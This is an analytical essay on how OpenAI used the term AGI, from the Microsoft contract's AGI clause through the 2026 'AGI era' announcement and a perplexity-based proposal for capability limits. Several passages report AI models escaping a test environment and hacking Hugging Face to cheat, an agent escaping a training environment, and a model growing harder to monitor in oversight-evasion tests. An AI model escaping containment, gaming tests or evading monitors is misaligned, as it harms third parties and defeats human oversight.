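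If OpenAI promised AGI to investors while telling the public that the word meant nothing, its fundraising documents would show it. Emails about how to talk to lawmakers would be stronger evidence, and court cases sometimes make such material public. Tegmark offered no evidence of this kind, and OpenAI's public behavior fits his charge poorly. Its leaders kept saying openly that they were building AGI, and superintelligence, the aim they talked about instead, is unlikely to reassure regulators. Dropping the word "AGI" would also do little to exempt OpenAI from regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classifies AI systems mainly by their use, and identifies the most powerful general models partly by the amount of computation used to train them.

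A better version of Tegmark's charge concerns where Altman wants regulation to begin. In the October interview with a16z, he said that most regulation probably had a lot of downside, and that only "extremely superhuman" models were worth very careful safety testing. If AGI is not a useful threshold and regulation should wait for systems far beyond it, then no model at or just above human level would face such tests. That would suit OpenAI, but Altman would say the same thing if he sincerely believed, as he had argued in 2024, that the worst dangers come later. His words alone therefore don't show whether he was motivated by self-interest or belief. Evidence that OpenAI opposed specific bills covering models at around human level would be more telling.

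WIRED objected that a company with no end date also has no deadline. This objection is the easiest to check, because Altman had given dates. In late 2024 he told the startup investor Y Combinator that AGI might come in 2025, according to Goldman, and in January 2025 he told Bloomberg that it would probably arrive during President Trump's term. If AGI has already gone by at some unspecified moment, neither forecast can be shown to be wrong. The remark "Okay, fine, we built AGIs" was made in December 2025, within the period of the earlier forecast.

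A critic trying to show that OpenAI was escaping a deadline would have to find a date that passed without the company admitting the miss. The dates for AGI itself are nearly useless for this because Altman never said which definition he had in mind. The research goals are a better test. OpenAI set them voluntarily and published them in the same livestream in which Altman put the company's commitments for computing infrastructure at about $1.4 trillion, when a missed date would have been embarrassing. A company that only wanted to avoid deadlines would not have done this. However, the goals would bind OpenAI only if it reported on them when they fell due, using a definition it had published beforehand.

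## The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract, 2019 to April 2026

From 2019, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained terms, usually called the AGI clause, that would change Microsoft's rights when AGI arrived. The companies were negotiating over what would happen at that point the summer Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". The Decoder remarked that the term was apparently still useful enough to base deals worth billions on.

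OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms at least twice before they apparently dropped the clause in April 2026. They announced some versions, while others came out through a court case or leaks to journalists.

| Version | Who decided | Test | What Microsoft stood to lose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | The Charter definition, applied to a single system | Rights to the AGI system, and on some accounts all its licenses | OpenAI's announcement and website; the contract, a trial exhibit |
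| 2023 | OpenAI's board, perhaps limited by the profit test | The Charter definition, plus systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit | Later models, though one source denied this for anything built by 2030 | Leaked documents and unnamed sources |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel | Undisclosed | Exclusive rights, a share of OpenAI's revenue, access to research methods | The companies' announcement |
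| February 2026 | As in October 2025 | "Unchanged", still undisclosed | As in October 2025 | Joint statement |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the published terms show | None | No payments; its license runs through 2032 | The companies' announcement |

### A license that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power and did not want to build a product because it thought doing so would change its focus. Instead, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a license went against its mission. By his account, OpenAI could withhold a dangerous system well before AGI, so the AGI limit was a second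 safeguard.

In the same announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one human, like a combination of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It uses the Charter definition rather than Brockman's, except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

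The contract's use of the singular could have mattered if OpenAI had built several specialized models that covered most paid work only together. OpenAI could have claimed AGI under the Charter, but Microsoft could have replied that no single system met the contract's definition.

The definition doesn't explain how to apply it, and according to OpenAI's website, the company's own board would do so. OpenAI could therefore use a vague test to decide that Microsoft had lost its rights. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. By 2025 Microsoft had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's technology, and the clause had become a serious business risk.

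Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. OpenAI's web page, as CryptoSlate quoted it, excluded the AGI system itself from Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reported that a declaration would also end Microsoft's existing licenses. But Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, reported that Microsoft could keep the models it already had and risked losing only later ones.

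OpenAI's wording fits the narrower reading better. Under that reading, Copilot would have kept working, but on a model that competitors would soon have overtaken. Microsoft could not easily have protected itself by building AGI first because, according to Ticong, the contract also barred it from using OpenAI's research to do so.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a further test for AGI. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. OpenAI had told investors in documents that this total was about $100 billion. Some reports call this threshold "sufficient AGI".

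The figure comes from the profit cap. Under the test, AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay its earliest investors everything they were due. This protected Microsoft well, since it would lose access only when OpenAI could afford to pay it off. In 2023, the columnist Matt Levine had imagined much the same scene, in which OpenAI's board hands the investors a check for their capped return, says goodbye and goes back to working for humanity.

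The reported $100 billion profit threshold is a poor test of whether a machine is AGI. A company might eventually earn that much from an assistant that only answered questions and drafted emails. A system that could do most paid work might earn very little if several competitors had one too, because they would undercut each other's prices. The reported wording also sets no time limit, so profits of $5 billion a year would reach the threshold in 20 years and profits of $50 billion a year would reach it in two.

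The word "ability" adds another difficulty because it refers to what the systems could earn. OpenAI could have argued that a new model met the test before it had made any money, but that would have required a profit forecast. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that OpenAI was then losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

It is also unclear how the profit test related to the board's power to declare AGI. The Decoder describes the test as an addition to the older definition, so OpenAI would have needed a system that both outperformed people at most valuable work and could earn the required profit. That would have stopped the board from declaring AGI early. Ticong describes the profit threshold as an alternative to a declaration, so Microsoft could have lost its rights through either one. The passage from The Information supports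 the first reading, since it contains the word "only".

One of The Information's sources said that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That conflicts with the outlet's 2025 report that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access before then, though the two accounts may describe different parts of the contract. The investor documents give reasonable support for the $100 billion figure, but neither company has published the 2023 terms, so whether the board could have acted alone remains an open question.

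### The expert panel

By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into an ordinary company with shares and needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish the conversion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September (Windows Central, *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*) and a full agreement on October 28.

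OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In exchange for the restructuring and more freedom to work with other companies, OpenAI gave up its board's sole authority to make that declaration. Microsoft gained rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It could also pursue AGI itself. Nolan (2025) wrote that Microsoft appeared on the surface to have won substantial concessions.

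Microsoft still had a good deal to lose if OpenAI reached AGI. Its exclusive rights, including the right to host OpenAI's programming interface on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, lasted only until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the share as roughly 20%.

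Losing that share would have cost Microsoft less than the full value of the payments, because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI. On $100 of revenue, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $20. If the payments had stopped, OpenAI would have kept the $20, and Microsoft's stake in that money would have been worth about $5.40, leaving Microsoft with a net loss of about $14.60 before tax. The agreement thus gave OpenAI a continuing reason to declare AGI and gave Microsoft a reason to hope that the panel would disagree.

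The companies used "declared" for some of the terms and "verified" for others. Until AGI was declared, any model that Microsoft built toward AGI with OpenAI's technology had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI described those limits as far above the scale of the leading systems. Read literally, a declaration by OpenAI alone would have freed Microsoft from the limits, but the payments would have continued until the panel verified the declaration. The announced terms did not give the panel power to act before a declaration, so if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

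The expert panel let Microsoft and OpenAI sign an agreement about AGI without settling on a definition. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not named the experts, their criteria or the definition they would use. Altman and Nadella did not give a definition or a timeline in a joint podcast either.

It is unclear what happened to the $100 billion test. The restructuring abolished the profit cap on the same day, so investors no longer had a "maximum total profit" for OpenAI's systems to generate. Either the companies kept the old figure as a fixed number, or they wrote a new test, or the panel would have used the 2019 definition.

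### The end of the clause

OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding on February 27, 2026, including up to $50 billion from Amazon, which competes with Microsoft in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not disclose the definition.

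That morning Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Altman on television whether the new deals had terms like Microsoft's, according to CNBC's transcript (2026). Altman confirmed that the Microsoft clause still existed, but said OpenAI was not signing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached" because it now thought AGI was "a near term thing". An AGI clause is easy for an investor to accept when AGI seems remote, but once AGI seems close, the investor would be paying for rights that might end within a few years.

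Two months later the clause was apparently gone. On April 27, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it the same share of revenue until the end of 2030, up to an overall cap, and that these payments were "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI 20% of its own sales of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft had worried that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon would breach the contract, and that Altman and Nadella negotiated the new terms personally.

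Neither company explicitly announced the end of the AGI clause. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, as did *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The inference is sound for the payments and the exclusive rights. The only part of the clause that may remain concerns Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which the panel's verdict could have ended before 2030. The April announcement does not mention those methods or the panel.

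Under the new terms, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI. That is a little surprising, because Brockman was saying that spring that AGI would arrive within a couple of years. If he was right and the panel agreed, OpenAI might have saved two or more years of payments under the old terms. Its leaders may have doubted that the panel would agree, or they may have thought the cap and the freedom to sell on other clouds were worth more.

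### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon paid $15 billion of its investment first and held back $35 billion. Shortly before the deal, The Information reported that the rest would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public, and that the companies were still negotiating the terms (The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026)).

Amazon confirmed only half of this in its filing with the US securities regulator. It had to invest the remainder if OpenAI listed its shares or met "specified milestones", and it could choose to invest sooner. GeekWire found that Amazon had redacted the milestone that would force it to pay, and took Altman's remark on CNBC as a sign that AGI was not involved. The remark does not settle the matter, because a deal could release money at AGI without ending there.

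Amazon had paid the full amount by August 2026, although OpenAI had not gone public, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026). Amazon could also pay voluntarily, so the payment does not show that OpenAI had met a milestone, let alone one about AGI. The Microsoft contract therefore remains the only confirmed case in which OpenAI's commercial terms depended on AGI.

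### Whether the contract explains the change in language

Heath suspected in 2024 that Altman was lowering the threshold for AGI because declaring it had been achieved would release OpenAI from parts of its contract with Microsoft.

| Date | The contract | What OpenAI's leaders said about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2023 terms in force | It will change the world "much less than we all think" |
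| December 2024 | Leak of the $100 billion test | It will come sooner than most people think and "matter much less" |
| February 2025 | 2023 terms in force | It is "a weakly defined term" |
| June to August 2025 | Negotiations over the clause | What it is "doesn't matter"; it is "not a super useful term" |
| October 2025 | Agreement on the expert panel | The term is "hugely overloaded" |
| December 2025 to early 2026 | Panel terms in force | "Okay, fine, we built AGIs"; then a similar claim, withdrawn as "spiritual" |
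| February 2026 | Definition "unchanged" | It is "a near term thing" |
| April 2026 | Payments no longer depend on AGI | OpenAI is "70-80% there" (Brockman, that spring) |

Altman had begun to play AGI down by January 2024, well over a year before the reported negotiations over the clause. The contract was in force throughout, so it might explain why he was always careful with the term, but it less easily explains the timing of this change. The contract's only known change shortly before his Davos remarks was its new terms of 2023. If those terms required $100 billion in potential profit, Altman could not have met that requirement by describing AGI as something modest.

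OpenAI's interest in a low or high bar for AGI also depended on whether it meant to declare AGI or only to use the clause in bargaining. A low bar would have helped if the board had planned a declaration and the profit test had not prevented it. But Microsoft would surely have gone to court, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power and later for consent to the restructuring. A high bar would have reassured Microsoft but made the clause nearly useless in bargaining.

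A vague threshold for AGI suited OpenAI best while it was negotiating. Microsoft could not rule out OpenAI declaring AGI, so it had a reason to make concessions to remove that risk, and OpenAI did not have to defend any particular definition. After October 2025, vagueness was less useful because OpenAI also had to convince the panel.

Altman's remarks of mid-2025 fit this account only loosely. Calling AGI a term that didn't matter could have made it easier for OpenAI to trade the clause away. But it also weakened the threat to declare AGI, since the board would have had to explain why its chief executive thought the question unimportant. A prediction of early AGI could equally be read as an attempt to frighten Microsoft. Because the account can explain both kinds of remark, neither is much evidence for it.

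The evidence is stronger that the contract made OpenAI careful. Altman's footnote about the contract in *Three Observations* and the dispute over the unreleased paper on levels of AI both show OpenAI trying not to affect the contract by accident. They don't show that the contract led Altman to think AGI would matter less, or to say so without believing it.

For six months under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have declared AGI and asked the panel to end its payments to Microsoft. Even a modest chance of success might have been worth a lot of money, but OpenAI did not try, and Altman took back his claim in Forbes within days. This suggests that OpenAI was not simply looking for the earliest excuse to declare AGI, though it does not prove that the money was irrelevant, because a failed declaration would have embarrassed OpenAI and angered a partner it still needed.

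Nadella had the opposite interest, because Microsoft had the most to lose from a declaration. In a February 2025 podcast he objected to companies declaring their own AGI milestones, and a year later he said that it was not up to him or Altman to declare one. His skepticism deserves the same caution as Altman's optimism. But his objection is a good one regardless of his interest, because a company that profits from a declaration should not make it. He and Altman accepted that principle, at least formally, when they agreed to the panel.

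The contract also cannot explain why much of the industry lost enthusiasm for the term AGI at about the same time, or why critics with no stake in it, such as Kapoor and Narayanan, had a low opinion of the term too.

After the April 2026 amendment, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI. If the clause had been holding OpenAI's leaders back, they should then have spoken more freely. They did announce an "AGI era" about five months later, but they still did not formally declare AGI, so the contract was probably not the only reason for their caution.

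## The announcement of an "AGI era", July to December 2026

Altman used a stronger term than AGI in July 2026. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on July 25. He called it the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October 2025 he had agreed with Ben Horowitz that AGI would not be the singularity.

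The singularity is no better defined than AGI. ABC News described it as the point at which AI can improve itself, with rapid progress that may be hard to control. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compared Altman's view with that of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book popularized the term. Kurzweil expected AI to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045, in an unmistakable break after which nobody could predict progress. Altman expects a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. No such break had happened by July 2026, so Altman's claim was premature by Kurzweil's definition. It is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim by Altman's definition, because he can take each new ability as another sign that the change has begun.

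Days before the episode came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to find material that would help them cheat on the test. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, told Fortune that this was not the singularity. Losing control of an AI would be part of it, he said, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson is right about the hack, but neither ABC News nor Fortune quotes Altman citing it as evidence of the singularity.

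Altman was more definite the following month, forecasting that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, TIME, August 26). Mark Chen, a leader of OpenAI's research, gave a more cautious estimate. Altman's forecast had a date, unlike most of his earlier ones, but he would judge whether it had come true, and outsiders would not necessarily see the system. Eight days later Brockman suggested that customers could already use it.

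### What Brockman affirmed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first to a limited set of organizations. The company had trained it to operate a computer as a person does, by filling in forms, working through spreadsheets and moving between web pages. Its training run was OpenAI's largest so far, and the first in which earlier models did a significant part of the supervision. The day before the launch, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would set the pace of releases from then on.

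Brockman's statements about AGI at the press briefing varied widely in strength. The weakest was that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also thought it was reasonable for people to call Astra the first AGI, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. He went further in remarks that The Washington Post reported and The Next Web repeated in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He left it to each reader to judge whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

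Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* accurately reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not commit the company to either view.

A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, a reference to the clause in the Microsoft contract that the companies had apparently dropped in April. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

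The reporter had asked whether OpenAI was making a declaration, but this answer was about what a declaration would do. Altman had also used the word "spiritual" in February, when he took back his claim that OpenAI had basically built AGI. Brockman used it about a milestone that he thought OpenAI had passed, so by September the word could accompany either a claim to have reached AGI or a denial.

"Mission concept" is a little more informative, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But it also bears on the Charter's promise to assist a rival that came close to AGI first. If Brockman was right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can now come close first, so the promise can no longer apply. OpenAI would have had to address this if it had formally declared AGI, but its president was only giving a personal opinion.

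Brockman does not define AGI in any of these accounts, and journalists supplied different definitions, so their readers would have judged Astra by quite different standards. The Next Web used OpenAI's 2023 phrase, "generally smarter than humans". Fortune recalled that OpenAI had once defined AGI as an automated system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. That is a loose version of the Charter's definition, which requires a system to outperform people, but only at "most" such work.

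Brockman may have been using his own definition from the spring, when he described an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. His emphasis on Astra's computer skills fits that definition. He said then that OpenAI was "70-80%" of the way there and that he expected it to arrive within a couple of years. If he was using the same definition, the rest took only a few months. He also told reporters that AGI remained a "gray, fuzzy thing" and had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected. Someone with that view could go from 80% to declaring that AGI had arrived without much having changed.

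Leaving the decision to users is reasonable for some purposes. An accountant who tries Astra for a month will know better than OpenAI whether it can do that accountant's job. But the Charter definition concerns most of the work in the economy, and each user sees only a small part of it. Combining the experience of users in many occupations would take a study, with rules about what counts as outperforming a person.

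The term AGI had no effect on how OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI had judged that the model reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, which means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. The company therefore delayed the launch to add safeguards and blocked the most advanced of these abilities for ordinary customers. The US government also reviewed the model before release, and Brockman said that officials did not ask for any changes. The Next Web pointed out that this review was voluntary and that the June executive order behind it did not authorize the government to require a license. In 2018 OpenAI had expected its obligations to change with the arrival of AGI, but in 2026 they changed because of a much narrower ability that testers could check.

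### The reactions

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, concluded that AGI had become "a marketing term". He argued that nobody could agree on a definition, not even OpenAI and Microsoft when a contract depended on it, so Brockman lost nothing by using the word to promote a product. Siegler found this flippant and blamed OpenAI for much of the confusion around the term. He thought a headline about AGI would lead people to expect the world to change overnight, and that when it didn't, the announcement would feed the backlash against AI and distract from real progress.

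Brockman chose a product launch for his remark and must have known that "Welcome to the AGI era" would make headlines. But his hedges weakened the message, and a company that cared only about publicity could have declared AGI outright. He may have both believed what he said and seen its value as advertising, and Siegler's argument does not depend on his being insincere. Siegler thought the use of earlier models to supervise Astra's training mattered more than anything said about AGI, because it was a step toward recursive self-improvement.

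Researchers who had worked on AGI long before OpenAI adopted the term objected on different grounds. Goertzel had been using Astra and told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He valued the speed but thought the system lacked a creative spark. His point about speed is a weak objection under the Charter definition, because a system that did everything an expert could do, in less time, would outperform people at a great deal of paid work. The lack of a creative spark matters more if AGI must be able to come up with new ideas, as Altman suggested in 2025 when he offered autonomous scientific discovery as a test.

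Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another early AGI researcher, objected to how Astra and similar models reach their answers. He thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use enormous computing power on a simple question. In his view, it would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better despite having read far less. Whether this counts against Brockman depends on whether intelligence means what a system can do or how efficiently it learns. The Charter and Google DeepMind's levels are both based on what a system can do. An employer would mostly use the same standard, since a wasteful machine that does the job is still useful if it is cheap enough. Bach's standard matters more for predicting how a system will handle an unfamiliar problem, for which it has little to draw on.

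Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the large language models of the time qualified as AGI because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality as separate from skill, so he counts the first large language models as general although they could barely write, and a pocket calculator as narrow although it is superhuman. Predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

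One objection is that human language does not work like this, since people who lose the ability to speak after a brain injury can often still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas accepts that, but says that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly. His position is consistent, and it broadly matches DeepMind's scale, which in 2023 rated ChatGPT as the lowest grade of general AI. But it also makes the question much less interesting. If AGI arrived with models that could attempt anything and did much of it badly, then its arrival changed little, as Altman had forecast, but only because the standard for AGI was so low.

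Goertzel and Bach thought the announcement was premature, and Agüera y Arcas thought it was years late. They might still have agreed on whether Astra could do a particular job. They disagreed about which abilities a system needs to count as AGI, and further tests of Astra would not settle that.

### The proposal for limits

By early October, some people in the field were discussing a cap on the intelligence of AI models. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) reported that the idea was a main topic at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, and attributed the new urgency partly to the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI.

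On November 30 he and Brockman proposed such a cap themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. To pass each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The word has a second meaning in Washington because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.

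The proposal departs from Altman's 2025 plan in "The Gentle Singularity", which was to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. By November 2026 he and Brockman thought that solving alignment might not be enough. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, they wrote, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman had also dismissed the question of where to draw lines on a smooth curve of progress, but he was now asking the whole industry to draw some.

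He argues that the limits should apply to all laboratories because a cautious one would otherwise fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

But the proposal lacks most of what an agreement would need. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not name the first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which is more than OpenAI's leaders had ever offered for AGI.

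### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. A good model gives a high probability to the piece that actually follows.

Suppose a passage has four pieces, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.01. The fourth root of 0.01 is about 0.32, which is a kind of average probability per piece. Perplexity is 1 divided by that average, or about 3.2. The model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 3.2 equally likely options. A better model might give the same four pieces probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, for a perplexity of about 1.9. A model that was always certain and always right would score exactly 1. For *n* pieces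 with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A lower loss is better. The two models above have losses of about 1.15 and 0.63.

Pachocki (2026) makes the case for using this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 22. Predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. He thinks most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a very good compressor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. He published OpenAI's scores for its models since GPT-3.5, although they would help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. OpenAI had measured the scores on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

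| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the losses, and the perplexities follow from them. One difficulty with using the measure to set a limit is that the differences look small. The average probability given to the correct piece of text rose only from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that did new mathematics.

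Progress on the measure has also sped up. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the AI evaluation group METR, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take well over two years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, leaving little time for laboratories to agree on a limit, let alone to show that their safeguards are good enough to go beyond it.

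The limits are supposed to be relative to people, but perplexity only measures how well a model predicts a text. To turn a score into a limit on how far AI exceeds humans, someone would have to know which abilities appear at which score. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's scale. A limit could still work as a warning point, at which a laboratory has to stop and examine what it has built, even if nobody can say in advance what it will find.

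### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's essay and agreed on the aim, which for him was to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He thought loss was an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

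It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own index of general capability, where higher is better. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page by oaoage, reports the figures below.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
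| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the laboratories had agreed that no model could have a loss below 0.90, the agreement would have barred GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The second drawback Kaplan names is that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. Each laboratory also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to 0.8 at Anthropic. Outsiders can compare only how steeply the curves fall. A laboratory could still keep to limits on its own scale, but it would be judging its own results, as OpenAI's leaders did when they assigned its models to the five levels.

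His last objection is that a cap on pretraining, the first stage of training, would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he wrote, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). One plausible reason is that a model rewarded for high scores may learn to get them in ways its developers did not want. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test.

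Much depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve a model without better pretraining. If Pachocki is right that later techniques mostly harness existing intelligence, their gains should run out, so a limit on loss would eventually limit overall progress. Kaplan's figures don't rule this out, but they show a gain of 22 points on the index from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz noted something similar in OpenAI's curve. Pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the progress of that period. It would track progress better in 2026, when pretraining has been improving quickly again.

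The two companies partly agree. Kaplan himself said that Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would emphasize the other measurements, namely general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggested having outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, which Altman and Brockman had left out. As a rival, Anthropic has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but its objections rest mostly on OpenAI's published data.

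Monitoring may prove the most urgent of these measurements, since the first limit is supposed to depend on it. At the September launch, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than the company wanted in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, but OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious. The November proposal, read strictly, might therefore have applied to a model OpenAI was already selling.

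### "On the eve of the singularity"

On December 6 Andreessen Horowitz released another podcast with Altman. He said that "the SF crowd", meaning people in San Francisco's technology industry, was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. This put the singularity in the future, although he had said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon and in July 2026 that it was already in the singularity.

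He probably meant different things in July and December. In December he described daily life once AI could make discoveries "at this incredible rate", and predicted that the next models would invent things that had been impossible before, perhaps including nanobots and space elevators. That period had not begun. In July he seems to have meant that the progress people once joked about had become real. Both claims can be true, but only because the word has no fixed meaning. A listener who heard just one of them would have been misled about the date.

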